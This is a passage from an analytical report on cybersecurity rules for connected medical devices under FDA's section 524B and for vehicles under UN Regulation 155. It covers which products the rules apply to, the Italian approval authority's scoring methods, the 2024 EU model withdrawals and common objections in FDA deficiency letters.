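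For clinical trials, FDA recommends a smaller set of documents, consisting of the global, multi-patient harm and updatability views, use case views for functions with safety risks, and an SBOM. The full threat model could be helpful, but FDA does not specifically recommend it at this stage. The consent form should cover cybersecurity risks to participants. FDA can approve a trial and still raise new security concerns when the manufacturer applies to sell the device.

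This flexible approach avoids the sharp line between the 2018 tiers, but it leaves manufacturers less certain about how much they need to submit. It also relies on their judgement, because the amount they submit depends on the risks they have found. A manufacturer that overlooks mass restarts will rate its monitor as less risky and may submit fewer views. FDA recommends that manufacturers discuss their security design with the agency early in development, when changing it is relatively easy.

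## 2022 to 2026: Which devices and vehicles fall under the duty

Both regimes use a product's technical features to decide who must comply. A medical device generally falls under section 524B if it contains software and can connect to the internet. A vehicle falls under Regulation 155 if it belongs to a listed category and has at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as the brakes. Neither test depends on how severe an attack could be.

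### What section 524B demands

Section 524B became law on 29 December 2022 and took effect 90 days later, on 29 March 2023. Under the official text, the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, anyone who submits a cyber device to FDA must:

- send FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure of flaws
- design, develop and maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones
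- provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components
- meet any further requirements that the government sets by regulation to demonstrate reasonable assurance.

The section does not mention a threat model or a risk assessment, and it does not define "reasonable assurance". In its guidance, FDA recommends a threat model among other documents and tells manufacturers to consider and use them to demonstrate that assurance. A manufacturer may offer other evidence, but under the section it must also submit whatever information FDA may require to ensure that the device complies. A manufacturer that leaves out the threat model can therefore expect FDA to ask what replaces it.

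A manufacturer that breaches the second duty, on secure processes and patches, commits a "prohibited act" under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the guidance as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer therefore risks legal action as well as a refusal.

### How FDA reads "ability to connect to the internet"

The U.S. Code defines a cyber device by three criteria. The device must include software that the submitter has validated, installed or authorised. It must have "the ability to connect to the internet". It must also have technological characteristics that the submitter has validated, installed or authorised and that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

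FDA reads the first two criteria broadly. Software includes firmware (the built-in software that runs hardware) and programmable logic. A device has the ability to connect if it can do so "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means". FDA gives a list of features that are enough, and says the list is not complete:

- a connection to a network, a server or a cloud service
- radio communication, such as Wi-Fi, a mobile phone link or Bluetooth
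- magnetic induction, which some implants use to exchange data with a programming unit held close to the body
- a hardware connector that could lead to the internet, such as a USB, ethernet or serial port.

FDA counts a port as an ability to connect to the internet even if only a technician uses it, and only briefly. It reasons that if a device can connect, somebody may connect it, whatever the manufacturer intended.

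A device can be exposed without its own internet connection, as the flaws in St. Jude's bedside transmitter showed. FDA's reading fits how attacks travel, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. A manufacturer could argue that Congress meant something narrower, since an implant with a magnetic link can't reach a website by itself.

FDA's reading appears only in guidance, so it is not binding. The agency first set it out in a draft, *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024), a year after the duty took effect. But a manufacturer that disputes the reading has to argue with the agency that decides whether its device can go on sale, so writing the documents would probably cost less.

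The third criterion excludes very little, because almost any device with software and a connection could be vulnerable to some attack.

### Which submissions count

The duty applies to five kinds of submission: the 510(k), the De Novo request, the PMA, the product development protocol (an alternative to the PMA) and the humanitarian device exemption (for devices that treat rare conditions). According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the duty also covers shortened forms of the 510(k) and supplements to a PMA or a humanitarian device exemption.

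Section 524B does not cover a connected device that needs none of these submissions, however easy the device is to attack. Many low-risk devices, for example, are exempt from the 510(k), and applications to run a clinical trial are not on the list. FDA's guidance covers exempt devices, devices in clinical trials, and devices with no connection, but for all three it only supplements FDA's general rules on safety and quality.

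Section 524B also does not cover products already on the market, as long as they stay the same. The law does not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023, and it sets no date by which older devices must comply. FDA can still act against an insecure older device under its general powers, as it did against Abbott in 2017, and Congress stated that the section leaves those powers intact.

### When a change brings in an older device

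An older device comes under section 524B when its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new submission. For example, an infusion pump that a company has sold since 2016 without ever writing a threat model would come under the section if the company made such a change.

If the company adds Wi-Fi, it needs the full set of documents. FDA's examples of changes that may affect cybersecurity include new connections and changes to encryption, authentication (how the device checks who is sending a command) and the way the device receives updates.

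If the company only changes how it sterilises the pump, FDA considers an effect on cybersecurity unlikely. The same goes for a change of materials, or a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. If such a change needs a submission, the company still has to deal with each duty, but with less paperwork:

| Duty | What FDA recommends or requires after a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity |
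|---|---|
| Plan for vulnerabilities | The full plan if FDA has never received one; otherwise a reference to the earlier submission and a summary of changes |
| Reasonable assurance | A description of whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, and of how the manufacturer fixed any uncontrolled risks since the last authorisation |
| SBOM | An SBOM, as for any other cyber device |

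The pump could therefore get through FDA review again without a threat model. The company has to state whether the pump has critical vulnerabilities, but it may not be able to answer reliably if it has never analysed how someone could attack the pump. The SBOM helps the reviewer somewhat, because it can reveal old components with known flaws. FDA also intends to consider known security concerns about a device, whatever the manufacturer is changing.

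In its more demanding 2024 draft, FDA recommended that manufacturers summarise all vulnerabilities identified since the last authorisation. It also recommended that they describe anything about the device that prevented better security and assess the residual risk. That would have made the makers of ageing devices explain their weak points even when they changed something unrelated. The final version leaves these recommendations out.

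Because the duty is tied to changes, the law could discourage some of the improvements it is meant to bring about. A manufacturer that wants to replace the pump's weak encryption may need to file a new submission with full documentation, but it may not have to file anything if it leaves the encryption alone.

### Which vehicles Regulation 155 covers

Regulation 155 applies to four categories of vehicle: M (passenger vehicles), N (goods vehicles), O (trailers) and L (two- and three-wheelers and light four-wheelers called quadricycles). A vehicle in one of these categories is covered if it has at least one electronic control unit, even if it has no internet connection or wireless hardware.

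Each country or region decides whether and when approval under the regulation becomes compulsory. In the EU, the duty started on 6 July 2022 for new types of passenger and goods vehicle and on 7 July 2024 for existing types, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). Vehicles built in small series have separate dates. The 2024 deadline applied to newly built vehicles of older designs, not to those already on the road, and some manufacturers withdrew models instead of updating them. Section 524B sets no such deadline for older designs, so an infusion pump unchanged since 2016 can stay on sale in the US, while a car design unchanged since then generally can't in the EU.

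### Motorcycles and electric bicycles

The UN vehicle forum extended Regulation 155 to motorcycles and the rest of category L in an amendment that took effect on 10 January 2025. Europe could instead have relied on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products in general. According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Act was too generic for vehicles, and Regulation 155 had already proved itself in the car industry.

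The EU then made the regulation compulsory for most of category L. It will apply to new types from 11 December 2027 and to existing types from 11 June 2029, according to ACEM (2025), the European motorcycle makers' association. The vehicles it covers are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, so manufacturers don't have to meet two sets of rules.

Regulation 155 makes a concession for designs that a manufacturer could not have developed under a certified CSMS. The concession ended in July 2024 for cars, trucks and trailers, but it still covers motorcycle types (category L) first approved before 1 July 2029. The EU's deadline for existing types is three weeks earlier, so manufacturers can use the concession for older motorcycles they want to keep selling in the EU.

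The EU exempted only one group from the duty, light L-category vehicles designed to be pedalled. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025) explains that, for cybersecurity purposes, these are technically no different from ordinary bicycles with pedal assistance, which come under the Cyber Resilience Act. Ordinary models make up about 97 percent of most bicycle makers' range, and the Commission wanted to spare these companies the paperwork of following a second set of rules for the other 3 percent.

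### Proposals on components and converted vehicles

Under Regulation 155, authorities approve whole vehicles, which leaves questions about equipment added later. For example, a fleet operator might install a tracking unit that reads data from a van's internal network. The van's manufacturer did not design the unit and may never have assessed it.

In April 2026 the UK proposed splitting the regulation into three parts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Part I would cover vehicles, as now. Part II would let the maker of a device such as the tracking unit get separate approval for it, and Part III would cover installing the device in a vehicle that already has approval.

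Japan's experts questioned how the idea would work but did not reject it. They asked whether Part II could include equipment already in an approved vehicle, whether one authority had to handle all three parts, and whether somebody had to reassess the whole vehicle after an installation. According to the replies, also on GlobalAutoRegs, different authorities could handle the parts and a full reassessment was unnecessary. The installer would have to consider only the risks from the interaction between the new device and the vehicle. Whether Part II could include a vehicle's existing equipment remained open.

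CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, welcomed Japan's questions and took a firmer position. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Component/STU type approval under UN R155*, CLEPA proposes that parts needed for the vehicle's original approval should not need separate approval. It argues that a vehicle's security depends on how its systems interact, and that only the vehicle manufacturer sees the whole design.

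This position saves CLEPA's members work, but the argument is sound for original parts. Approving each part separately could miss the kind of flaw that Checkoway and colleagues found between one company's software and another's. The argument doesn't apply to the tracking unit, because the vehicle manufacturer can't see a device that someone adds after the sale. A June 2026 paper on GlobalAutoRegs recommends that, if a component controls the vehicle or sends data to it, the vehicle manufacturer and the installer analyse the risks jointly and have contracts to share information about vulnerabilities.

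By September 2026 the task force had narrowed the proposal to components and was still discussing it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

Rules for converted vehicles are further along. Under guidance proposed in 2026, a company that converts an approved vehicle, such as by turning a van into a camper, needs a new approval unless it gives clear evidence that the original one remains valid. The May version of a companion amendment would exempt the company from assessing standard household, business or industrial equipment that connects to the vehicle only for power, such as an unmodified fridge. It would also exempt equipment with "negligible intrinsic cyber security risk" that connects only through an approved interface. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party adopted later versions of both texts in September 2026 and sent them to the forum for a decision in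 March 2027.

### Four products under both tests

The table applies each regime's test to all four products, even those the regime does not regulate. For the medical devices, it treats any built-in computer as an electronic control unit.

| Product | FDA's test: software and an ability to connect | Regulation 155's test: at least one control unit |
|---|---|---|
| Digital thermometer with no port or radio | Not covered | Would be covered |
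| Laboratory analyser with only a USB port | Covered, if it needs one of the five submissions | Would be covered |
| Trailer with an electronic brake controller | Would probably be covered, because of its data cable to the truck | Covered |
| Electric motorcycle with a phone app | Would be covered | Covered since January 2025 |

FDA's test excludes the thermometer, which seems right, because a test that covered any device containing a computer would require a risk assessment with very little benefit.

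The duty covers the analyser because it has a port, even if the laboratory never connects it to anything. The manufacturer could avoid the duty by removing the port and every other connection, but technicians would then have no easy way to update the software.

**The trailer** is covered even though it may have no internet connection of its own. This is reasonable because an attacker who had taken over the truck might be able to send false commands to the trailer's brakes. A simple trailer with no control unit falls outside the regulation. Each approval authority currently decides for itself whether a trailer falls outside and must record its reasons, according to a VCA paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The VCA suggested adding a procedure for such cases to the regulation, but the task force deferred the idea to a later workshop.

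The motorcycle easily meets both tests, but its manufacturer does not need EU approval for a new type until December 2027.

### Technical features, size or assessed risk

A test based on technical features is quick to apply and hard to dispute. A manufacturer knows early in development whether its product will have a USB port or a brake controller, and a regulator can check by looking at the design. But the test also covers some products that pose little danger, such as an analyser that never leaves a locked laboratory.

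Limiting the duty to certain categories also leaves out some dangerous products. A modern tractor can have many control units and a permanent internet connection, but agricultural vehicles are not among Regulation 155's four categories. A fleet operator's tracking unit falls outside the regulation because it is not a vehicle.

A test based on size, such as units sold or the manufacturer's revenue, would be just as easy to check and would pick out products for which one flaw could affect a great many people. But it would exempt small companies, including one that sells a few hundred insulin pumps with a flaw that could kill any of their users. Size matters only marginally in the vehicle rules, where the EU sets separate dates for small series, and section 524B has no size threshold.

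If the duty depends on assessed risk, the manufacturer usually makes the assessment that determines whether the duty applies, and it saves work by rating the risk low. The two tiers in FDA's 2018 draft had this problem. Even so, assessed risk seems the fairest basis, because the duty would fall on the products most worth examining.

Both regimes use a product's features to decide who must comply, then use its risk to decide how much to document or test. Section 524B also lets the government exempt whole types of device by publishing a list, which could exclude harmless products without relying on each manufacturer's opinion of its own device.

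The proposed exemption for converted vehicles would make the duty depend partly on assessed risk again. The company seeking the exemption would make the case that the risk is "negligible", which is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a fridge connects only for power. Requiring an approved interface limits the harm if that judgement is wrong, because the vehicle manufacturer should already have assessed what an attacker could do through that connection.

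## 2022 to 2026: How vehicle approval authorities judge a risk assessment

Regulation 155 requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment and "proportionate" mitigations, and each approval authority decides what meets those requirements. Italy's authority, part of the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, explained how it decides in a methods document dated July 2022. The document covers who reviews a vehicle, how long they have, what counts as a failure and how they turn findings into a score. It is version 1.0, and the ministry planned to revise it with experience, so current practice may differ in the details.

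### The reviewers and their timetable

A commission from the approval authority audits the manufacturer's CSMS, and a technical service assesses each vehicle type. In the Italian methods, the technical services are ministry offices, not private testing companies.

The vehicle team has a cybersecurity expert, a type approval expert and a manager who decides the outcome. One person can fill two of these roles if they meet the requirements for both. Every member needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture, or an equivalent, and a licence to practise. The manager and the cybersecurity expert also need five years' work in a technical service and a course of at least 40 hours on Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The type approval expert needs one year's experience.

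The cybersecurity expert must know the regulation and the security standards in depth, but doesn't need to have attacked or defended a computer system. Someone who has spent five years approving brakes could qualify by taking the course and learning the standards. Outside experts normally help with the tests, which may partly make up for the lack of practical security experience.

The ministry sets a maximum time for each step of a vehicle approval:

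| Step | Maximum days |
|---|---|
| Check that the CSMS certificate is valid | 2 |
| Review the documents | 3 |
| Prepare the assessment and tests | 2 |
| Assess the vehicle type on site | 3 |
| Repeat some of the tests | 2 |
| Write the report | 2 |
| Tell the manufacturer the findings | 1 |
| Issue the approval | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** |

Three days is a short time to read the risk assessment for a whole vehicle. A reviewer who worked eight hours a day and looked only at the 67 example threats in Annex 5 would have about 21 minutes for each. In the same three days, the team also has to review the mitigations, the manufacturer's test results and its dealings with suppliers. It can follow a few threats from the first rating to the final test, but it can't redo the analysis.

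The manufacturer supplies a "compliance matrix" that shows which of its documents addresses each requirement, so reviewers don't have to search for them. The commission has already spent up to 21 days reviewing the company's CSMS, including six on its documents and five on site, where it can read material too confidential to send. If the technical service still thinks the CSMS needs changes, it suspends the vehicle approval and notifies the authority and the manufacturer.

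### Signs of a poor risk process

The most specific criteria belong to the CSMS audit. For most requirements on the company's processes, the methods list warning signs, any one of which is enough to make the requirement "unfulfilled". The process for identifying risks has three:

- The manufacturer does not base it on a clearly defined set of assumptions.
- The manufacturer treats it as a "one-off" activity, or does not do it at all.
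- The manufacturer assesses vehicle types in isolation, without considering how they depend on and interact with other systems.

Suppose a carmaker's analysts rate an attack on the telematics unit as difficult because they believe outsiders can't send messages to it over the phone network. If they never write this assumption down, nobody will notice when a change in the network operator's settings makes it false. If they assess the unit only once, they won't revisit the rating even if someone notices the change. And if they assess the car in isolation, they may overlook the server that sends the unit its updates.

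The audit also covers what the company does with its results. A manufacturer fails if its risk assessments are too complex for decision-makers to use, if its inventory of assets is out of date, or if risks stay unresolved on a register for long periods while they wait for a senior decision or a budget. Its testing process fails if the company assumes that a vehicle is secure because "there have been no known problems to date", which is one of the arguments Medtronic made about its insulin pumps in 2011.

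A second list describes good practice, and an auditor may treat the requirement as fulfilled if everything on that list is true. A manufacturer could easily show no warning signs but lack one good practice. The methods include no rule for scoring this case, though the middle of the three scores would be the natural choice.

The vehicle checklist explains the purpose of each requirement and suggests evidence, but it has no such warning signs. Still, a risk assessment is required partly so that the manufacturer can show that it applied its audited process to this particular vehicle. An assessment without stated assumptions would therefore be hard to defend at this stage too.

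The ministry took the warning signs from the version of the UN interpretation document that the vehicle forum adopted in June 2022. That version updated the references to ISO/SAE 21434, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum has since amended the document again.

The wording probably comes from outside the vehicle industry. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says it developed its Cyber Assessment Framework, which uses the same structure, to assess operators of essential services. Under it, one sign of bad practice is normally enough for a verdict of "not achieved", according to UK Government Security. The vehicle text also contains what look like traces of an earlier document. One passage refers to "your vehicle types", as if written to the manufacturer, and another includes a warning about interactions between "IT and OT environments", where OT means operational technology, the systems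 that run industrial plants.

### How the scores add up

Inspectors give each item on a checklist 2 points if it exists and works, 1 if it exists but is incomplete, undocumented or only works some of the time, and 0 if it is missing or does not work. The vehicle checklist has eight items:

1. a valid CSMS certificate
2. management of risks from suppliers
3. an exhaustive risk assessment
4. protection against the risks in that assessment
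5. security for any part of the vehicle set aside for aftermarket software
6. sufficient testing before approval
7. the ability to detect, prevent and investigate attacks
8. cryptography that follows accepted standards, or a justification for using something else.

A vehicle type passes if its mean score is at least 1.7 and it has no 0.

| Scores | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six 2s and two 1s | 1.75 | Pass |
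| Five 2s and three 1s | 1.625 | Fail |
| Seven 2s and one 0 | 1.75 | Fail, because of the 0 |

The vehicle can therefore score 1 on at most two of the eight items. Because no item may score 0, a manufacturer can't make up for missing tests with excellent cryptography.

All the items count equally, so a weak risk assessment lowers the score no more than a weak justification for an unusual encryption method. A vehicle can pass with a 1 for both its risk assessment and its testing. This is hard to reconcile with Regulation 155, which tells authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer has failed even one requirement. There is no conflict if a 1 means that the manufacturer did the work but documented it badly. But if a 1 means that the assessment has gaps, the assessment isn't exhaustive, and the authority arguably should refuse approval.

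The CSMS audit has 14 items and a third possible result, a pass "with reservations". A manufacturer gets this result if its mean score is at least 1.4 but below 1.7 and it has no score of 0 on any item. It then has to make corrections and go through another audit, which the commission will repeat only once.

The audit form also adds one point to the total if an outside company carried out the manufacturer's tests. A manufacturer with nine 2s and five 1s has 23 points and a mean of 1.64, so it needs a second audit. The extra point raises its mean to 1.71, which is enough to pass without a second audit. The bonus gives manufacturers a reason to use independent testers, but it doesn't depend on what the testers find.

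Scores make it easier to compare decisions, and inspectors will probably agree more often on whether a process exists than on how good it is. But the pass mark looks more precise than it is, because someone still has to judge whether the analysis of the telematics unit is complete enough for a 2.

### Repeating the manufacturer's tests

A vehicle that passes the document review also needs satisfactory results in physical tests. Under the Italian ministry's methods, the technical service selects some of the tests that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has already done, and supervises testers as they repeat them at the manufacturer's site or in a laboratory. It bases its selection on the risk analysis and the earlier results, with particular attention to Annex 5.

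For example, the manufacturer may have reported that the telematics unit rejects software without a valid signature. An inspector can watch someone send the unit an unsigned update and see whether the unit rejects it. This is a good check that the report is accurate and the measure works on the vehicle under approval.

The authority repeats the manufacturer's tests and does not search for new weaknesses. If the manufacturer never tested the diagnostic port, the authority has no port test to repeat. Likewise, repeating St. Jude Medical's port test would not have revealed that a test for unauthorised access was missing.

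An inspector would have to notice from the documents that a test was missing. The interpretation document helps, because it suggests that manufacturers explain what they tested and why, which methods they used, who did the testing and what counted as a pass. The regulation also lets an authority or technical service run its own tests. But the Italian timetable allows only two days for testing, which is far too short for an attack like the one on the Jeep.

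### How authorities check one another's methods

Regulation 155 requires authorities to share their assessment methods with each other, but does not require them to publish the methods. Each authority uploads its methods in English to DETA, a secure UN database, at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. It must do this again whenever it changes the methods. The description must be detailed enough for other authorities to understand the minimum standard for each requirement and how the authority checks it.

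Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the first authority can't take a comment into account, the two authorities seek clarification under the 1958 Agreement. The UN working party on the regulation then has to agree on a common interpretation, which every authority must follow.

After granting an approval, the authority has 14 days to upload it and its supporting documents. As a second check, other countries may study them and raise a dispute.

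Both checks have weaknesses. An authority that uploads its methods as late as the rules allow could grant its first approval just as the comment period ends, before anyone has settled an objection. Nobody has to read another authority's files, and the people best able to do so are probably busy with their own applications. Manufacturers and researchers depend on what each authority chooses to publish. For example, they can't tell whether Italy's pass mark is strict or generous without seeing the methods of the German, Dutch or British authority.

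Authorities have also tried to agree on the details in workshops, mostly organised by Japan and the UN secretariat. They had held ten by May 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and 17 by May 2024. In autumn 2021, GlobalAutoRegs records, France announced that it was about to issue a CSMS certificate, and the working party made clear that the workshops should not stop countries from granting approvals. By January 2023 the participants had a table of shared questions and answers, which France, Germany and Italy suggested adding to the interpretation document.

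The authorities found it especially hard to decide when one of them should accept a CSMS certificate issued by another, and were still discussing this in September 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The question came up when several brands shared a project, or when more than one company built a vehicle in stages.

### Whether manufacturers can choose a lenient authority

Mutual recognition gives a manufacturer a reason to look for the authority that asks the fewest questions. Manufacturers do have a choice, because they typically use several approval authorities, according to industry associations' comments summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*.

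The duty to report refusals to other authorities limits this, as does the Italian application form, which requires the manufacturer to declare that it has not applied for the same approval elsewhere. These rules make it hard to try a second authority after the first refuses, but they don't stop a manufacturer from going to the most lenient authority first.

A manufacturer can also get its CSMS certificate from one authority and its vehicle approval from another. In June 2023, the vehicle forum amended the interpretation document to clarify that authorities may recognise each other's certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In August 2025, Germany proposed banning the use of separate authorities, and in March 2026 it reported a case in which this arrangement had caused problems with both assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026).

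Such problems could arise when authority A certifies a carmaker's processes and authority B approves its car. If A later discovers that the company has stopped looking for new threats and withdraws the certificate, B has to decide whether its own approval can stand, although it never audited those processes.

The working party adopted a rule in September 2026 requiring the same authority to issue both documents, and the forum is due to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026). The rule would apply only within one manufacturer's approval, so a company that converts vans could still use a different authority from the van's manufacturer (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

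Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers opposed the proposal. They argued that several authorities would approve the same management system, and that the legal consequences would be unclear if someone challenged one of the certificates. They wanted authorities to be free to agree to use an existing certificate, with the agreement noted in the approval documents. According to an earlier British paper, ordinary quality-management certificates carry no such restriction.

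Separate audits would add work, since a carmaker that uses three authorities could need three audits of the same processes. But three audits are more likely than one to find a weakness, and an authority that has done its own audit knows what it is relying on when it approves a car.

The rule would stop a manufacturer from combining an easily obtained certificate from one country with an approval from another, but the manufacturer could still get both from the most lenient authority. Germany's case suggests that some authorities are uneasy about relying on each other's audits, even though the system depends on mutual recognition. It does not show that any authority approves weak risk assessments.

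### Models that left the EU market in 2024

The regulation does not require authorities to publish their refusals. Its effect was much more visible when manufacturers stopped selling some older models in the EU before the July 2024 deadline for existing types.

Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU. A spokesman said converting the car's platform to meet the new cybersecurity rules would cost too much, according to CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). Porsche also ended EU sales of the petrol 718 Boxster and Cayman. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that compliance would have meant redeveloping the cars' electrical architecture, and Porsche already planned electric successors.

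Volkswagen gave similar reasons. Its small Up was among the models that disappeared, according to Fortune (2024). The German broadcaster DW quoted Thomas Schäfer, head of the VW brand, as saying a completely new electronic architecture "would simply be too expensive". A spokeswoman for the company's commercial vehicles said the T6.1 van would have needed "very high investments" shortly before its production ended, when its successors were already on sale. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to stop making older models.

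In these statements, the manufacturers describe a business decision, and none says that an authority had examined a risk assessment and rejected it. The withdrawals therefore show that the regulation made some old designs too expensive to keep, but we can learn little from them about how strictly authorities review risk assessments.

The regulation may not fully explain these changes either. S&P Global Mobility checked nine models that the press had linked to it and confirmed the link for five: the Boxster, the Cayman, the Macan, and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimated that adapting an existing model would easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. That is a modest sum for a carmaker, so the new electronic architecture that Schäfer described presumably costs far more. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reports that Porsche named the EU's General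 Safety Regulation as the main reason for withdrawing the Macan. That law makes Regulation 155 compulsory in the EU, but it also requires other safety features.

The concession for older designs was not enough for these cars, because it covers only the development phase. The Italian ministry's methods, following the UN interpretation document, still require full compliance during and after production. If the old electronics can't support the necessary protections, a retrospective risk assessment will document the problem without fixing it.

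Porsche kept selling the petrol Macan in the UK.

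## 2023 to 2026: How FDA turns back inadequate threat models

FDA can stop a submission at four points: when the file arrives, when staff screen the electronic form, during the detailed review, and at the final decision. At the first two, staff mostly check whether the right documents are included. Reviewers assess a threat model's quality only during the detailed review.

### Refusal to accept

In the traditional procedure, a lead reviewer goes through a checklist within 15 days of receiving the file. If the file falls short, FDA refuses to accept it, and the manufacturer has 180 days to fix the problems. If the reviewer misses the 15-day deadline, the file goes on to detailed review anyway, according to FDA.

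Section 524B took effect only three months after it became law, so some manufacturers probably had nearly finished files without the new documents. The day after the section took effect, FDA (2023) announced that until 1 October it would generally not refuse a file solely over information that the section required. Manufacturers still had to provide that information, but reviewers would work with them to get it during the review.

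When the transition ended on 1 October 2023, FDA said it expected manufacturers to have had enough time to prepare. That day, FDA also made its electronic template, eSTAR, compulsory for nearly all 510(k)s, and files prepared properly with eSTAR normally skip the acceptance check. FDA therefore became free to refuse files over missing cybersecurity information just as it largely replaced the refusal step for its most common type of review. eSTAR became compulsory for De Novo requests two years later and remains optional for PMAs.

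### Screening the electronic template

eSTAR is an interactive form to which the manufacturer attaches its documents. It shows only the questions that apply to the device, based on earlier answers. Giese (2026), in *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, a consultant's guide for manufacturers, reports that the cybersecurity questions are relevant to any device with a connection or a data port, and to any that can receive software updates.

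FDA's online portal rejects incomplete forms, and staff screen the completed ones. According to FDA's *eSTAR Program*, a completed form may fail if an answer is inaccurate or if none of the documents attached to a question is relevant to it. For example, if a manufacturer wrongly answers that a bedside monitor has no connections, the form leaves out the cybersecurity questions. FDA can then put the file on hold for up to 180 days, and closes it if the manufacturer doesn't send a corrected form in that time.

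This screening would catch a sales brochure attached in place of a threat model, but not a threat model that leaves out the USB port. Medcrypt, which sells security products to device makers, says on its page *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance, mapped clause by clause* that early rejections are rare and that FDA usually deals with thin cybersecurity documents in the detailed review.

### The additional-information letter

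During the detailed review, FDA raises larger problems in an additional-information letter, which the manufacturer has 180 days to answer in full. The manufacturer replies in its original eSTAR form, pasting in each of FDA's questions, writing an answer below it, and attaching the revised documents.

Six months is plenty of time to rewrite a threat model but can be short for changing a product. If the manufacturer discovers while answering the letter that all its monitors share one secret key, it may have to change the software and the factory process, repeat the tests and revise the documents. Giese advises manufacturers to work out the concern behind each question and ask FDA early about anything subjective. He also warns against promising a broad redesign before checking whether better analysis or a narrower countermeasure would be enough.

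FDA has no pass mark like the Italian vehicle authority's. In a webinar transcribed in FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a manufacturer asked what "reasonable" means in "reasonable assurance". Matthew Hazelett, an FDA cybersecurity policy analyst, answered that it depends on the documents as a whole, including the threats to the device, the countermeasures and how well they work.

### The nursing-station alarm

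Finally, a device can fail because FDA finds it "not substantially equivalent" to its predicate. FDA's guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station. A reviewer finds that the software carries more risk than its predicate because it lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. FDA may then ask for more performance data. If the data are inadequate, FDA would probably reject the software, because an attack could affect the accuracy of the alarms that hospital staff rely on to monitor patients.

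Answering a question in the 2024 webinar, Hazelett said performance data can include the threat model, risk assessment and architecture documents, as well as test results. An inadequate threat model can therefore contribute directly to a rejection.

FDA doesn't say whether the predicate in its example had encryption, and that may not matter. When FDA compares a device with its predicate, it also considers what has changed since the predicate's review, such as new attacks or weaker supplier support for software components. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the argument that its alarm is as secure as one FDA cleared in 2015, even if the 2015 product is still on sale.

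After a rejection, the manufacturer can add the encryption and file a new 510(k). For De Novo requests and PMAs, FDA considers cybersecurity when deciding whether the device is safe and effective.

The nursing station example is hypothetical. FDA adds the 510(k)s it clears to a public database every week, but it generally doesn't publish its rejections or its additional-information letters, so outsiders can't count how many devices it has turned back because of an inadequate threat model.

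### What reviewers object to

FDA does not seem to have published a tally of cybersecurity deficiencies either, but its staff have discussed some of them when answering manufacturers' questions. In an earlier webinar, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a participant described a letter he had received a few days before, in which FDA asked him to justify using STRIDE, the common threat checklist, and a well-known US government risk assessment method. He asked whether it was enough to reply that FDA's own guidance lists the risk method. FDA's Hazelett said no, because every method has strengths and weaknesses, and the manufacturer should explain why the one it chose suits its device.

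Hazelett also said that CVSS, the public scheme for scoring software flaws, helps companies decide which flaws to fix first but was not designed to show whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers that use it before approval therefore often have to adapt it.

The best available count of FDA's objections comes from Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy that sells help with submissions and with answering FDA's letters. *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*, by the firm's founder, Espinosa, covers more than 30 additional-information letters that the firm worked on, received through August 2026. Espinosa counted each issue once per letter, however often the reviewer raised it.

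| Subject of the objection | Share of letters |
|---|---|
| SBOM | 90% |
| Countermeasures described only in general terms | 70% |
| Security information for users | 70% |
| Security and penetration testing | 70% |
| Security risk assessment | 60% |
| Security risk management report | 50% |
| Known software defects left in the product | 50% |
| Threat model | 40% |
| Architecture views | 40% |
| Cloud services and who secures them | 40% |
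| Likelihood used instead of exploitability | 30% |

The SBOM leads the list. Manufacturers usually included one, but it lacked data such as the date when a supplier will stop supporting a component. One reviewer questioned components whose support had ended ten and sixteen years earlier. The threat models were also usually incomplete rather than missing.

Espinosa acknowledges that these are not rates for all submissions. The letters come from companies that chose this firm, and the study included only letters that raised cybersecurity issues, so it can't show how often FDA raises them. Companies that write good threat models without help may be missing from the sample. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, 12 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent.

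The firm created its own categories because FDA has no standard ones, and they affect the ranking. Espinosa counts threat models, risk assessments and architecture views separately, although a reviewer might treat all three as one gap. If they were combined, the single category would appear in at least 60 percent of the letters and possibly all.

This may partly explain why other lists put threat models first. Innolitics, the consultancy where Giese is a partner, quotes objections from several letters in *How to Avoid 14 Common FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2024) but gives no counts. The first item on its list combines threat models and risk assessments, and Innolitics calls it one of FDA's most frequent objections. In the example given, the reviewer faulted a manufacturer for "not evaluating risks from all relevant threat sources".

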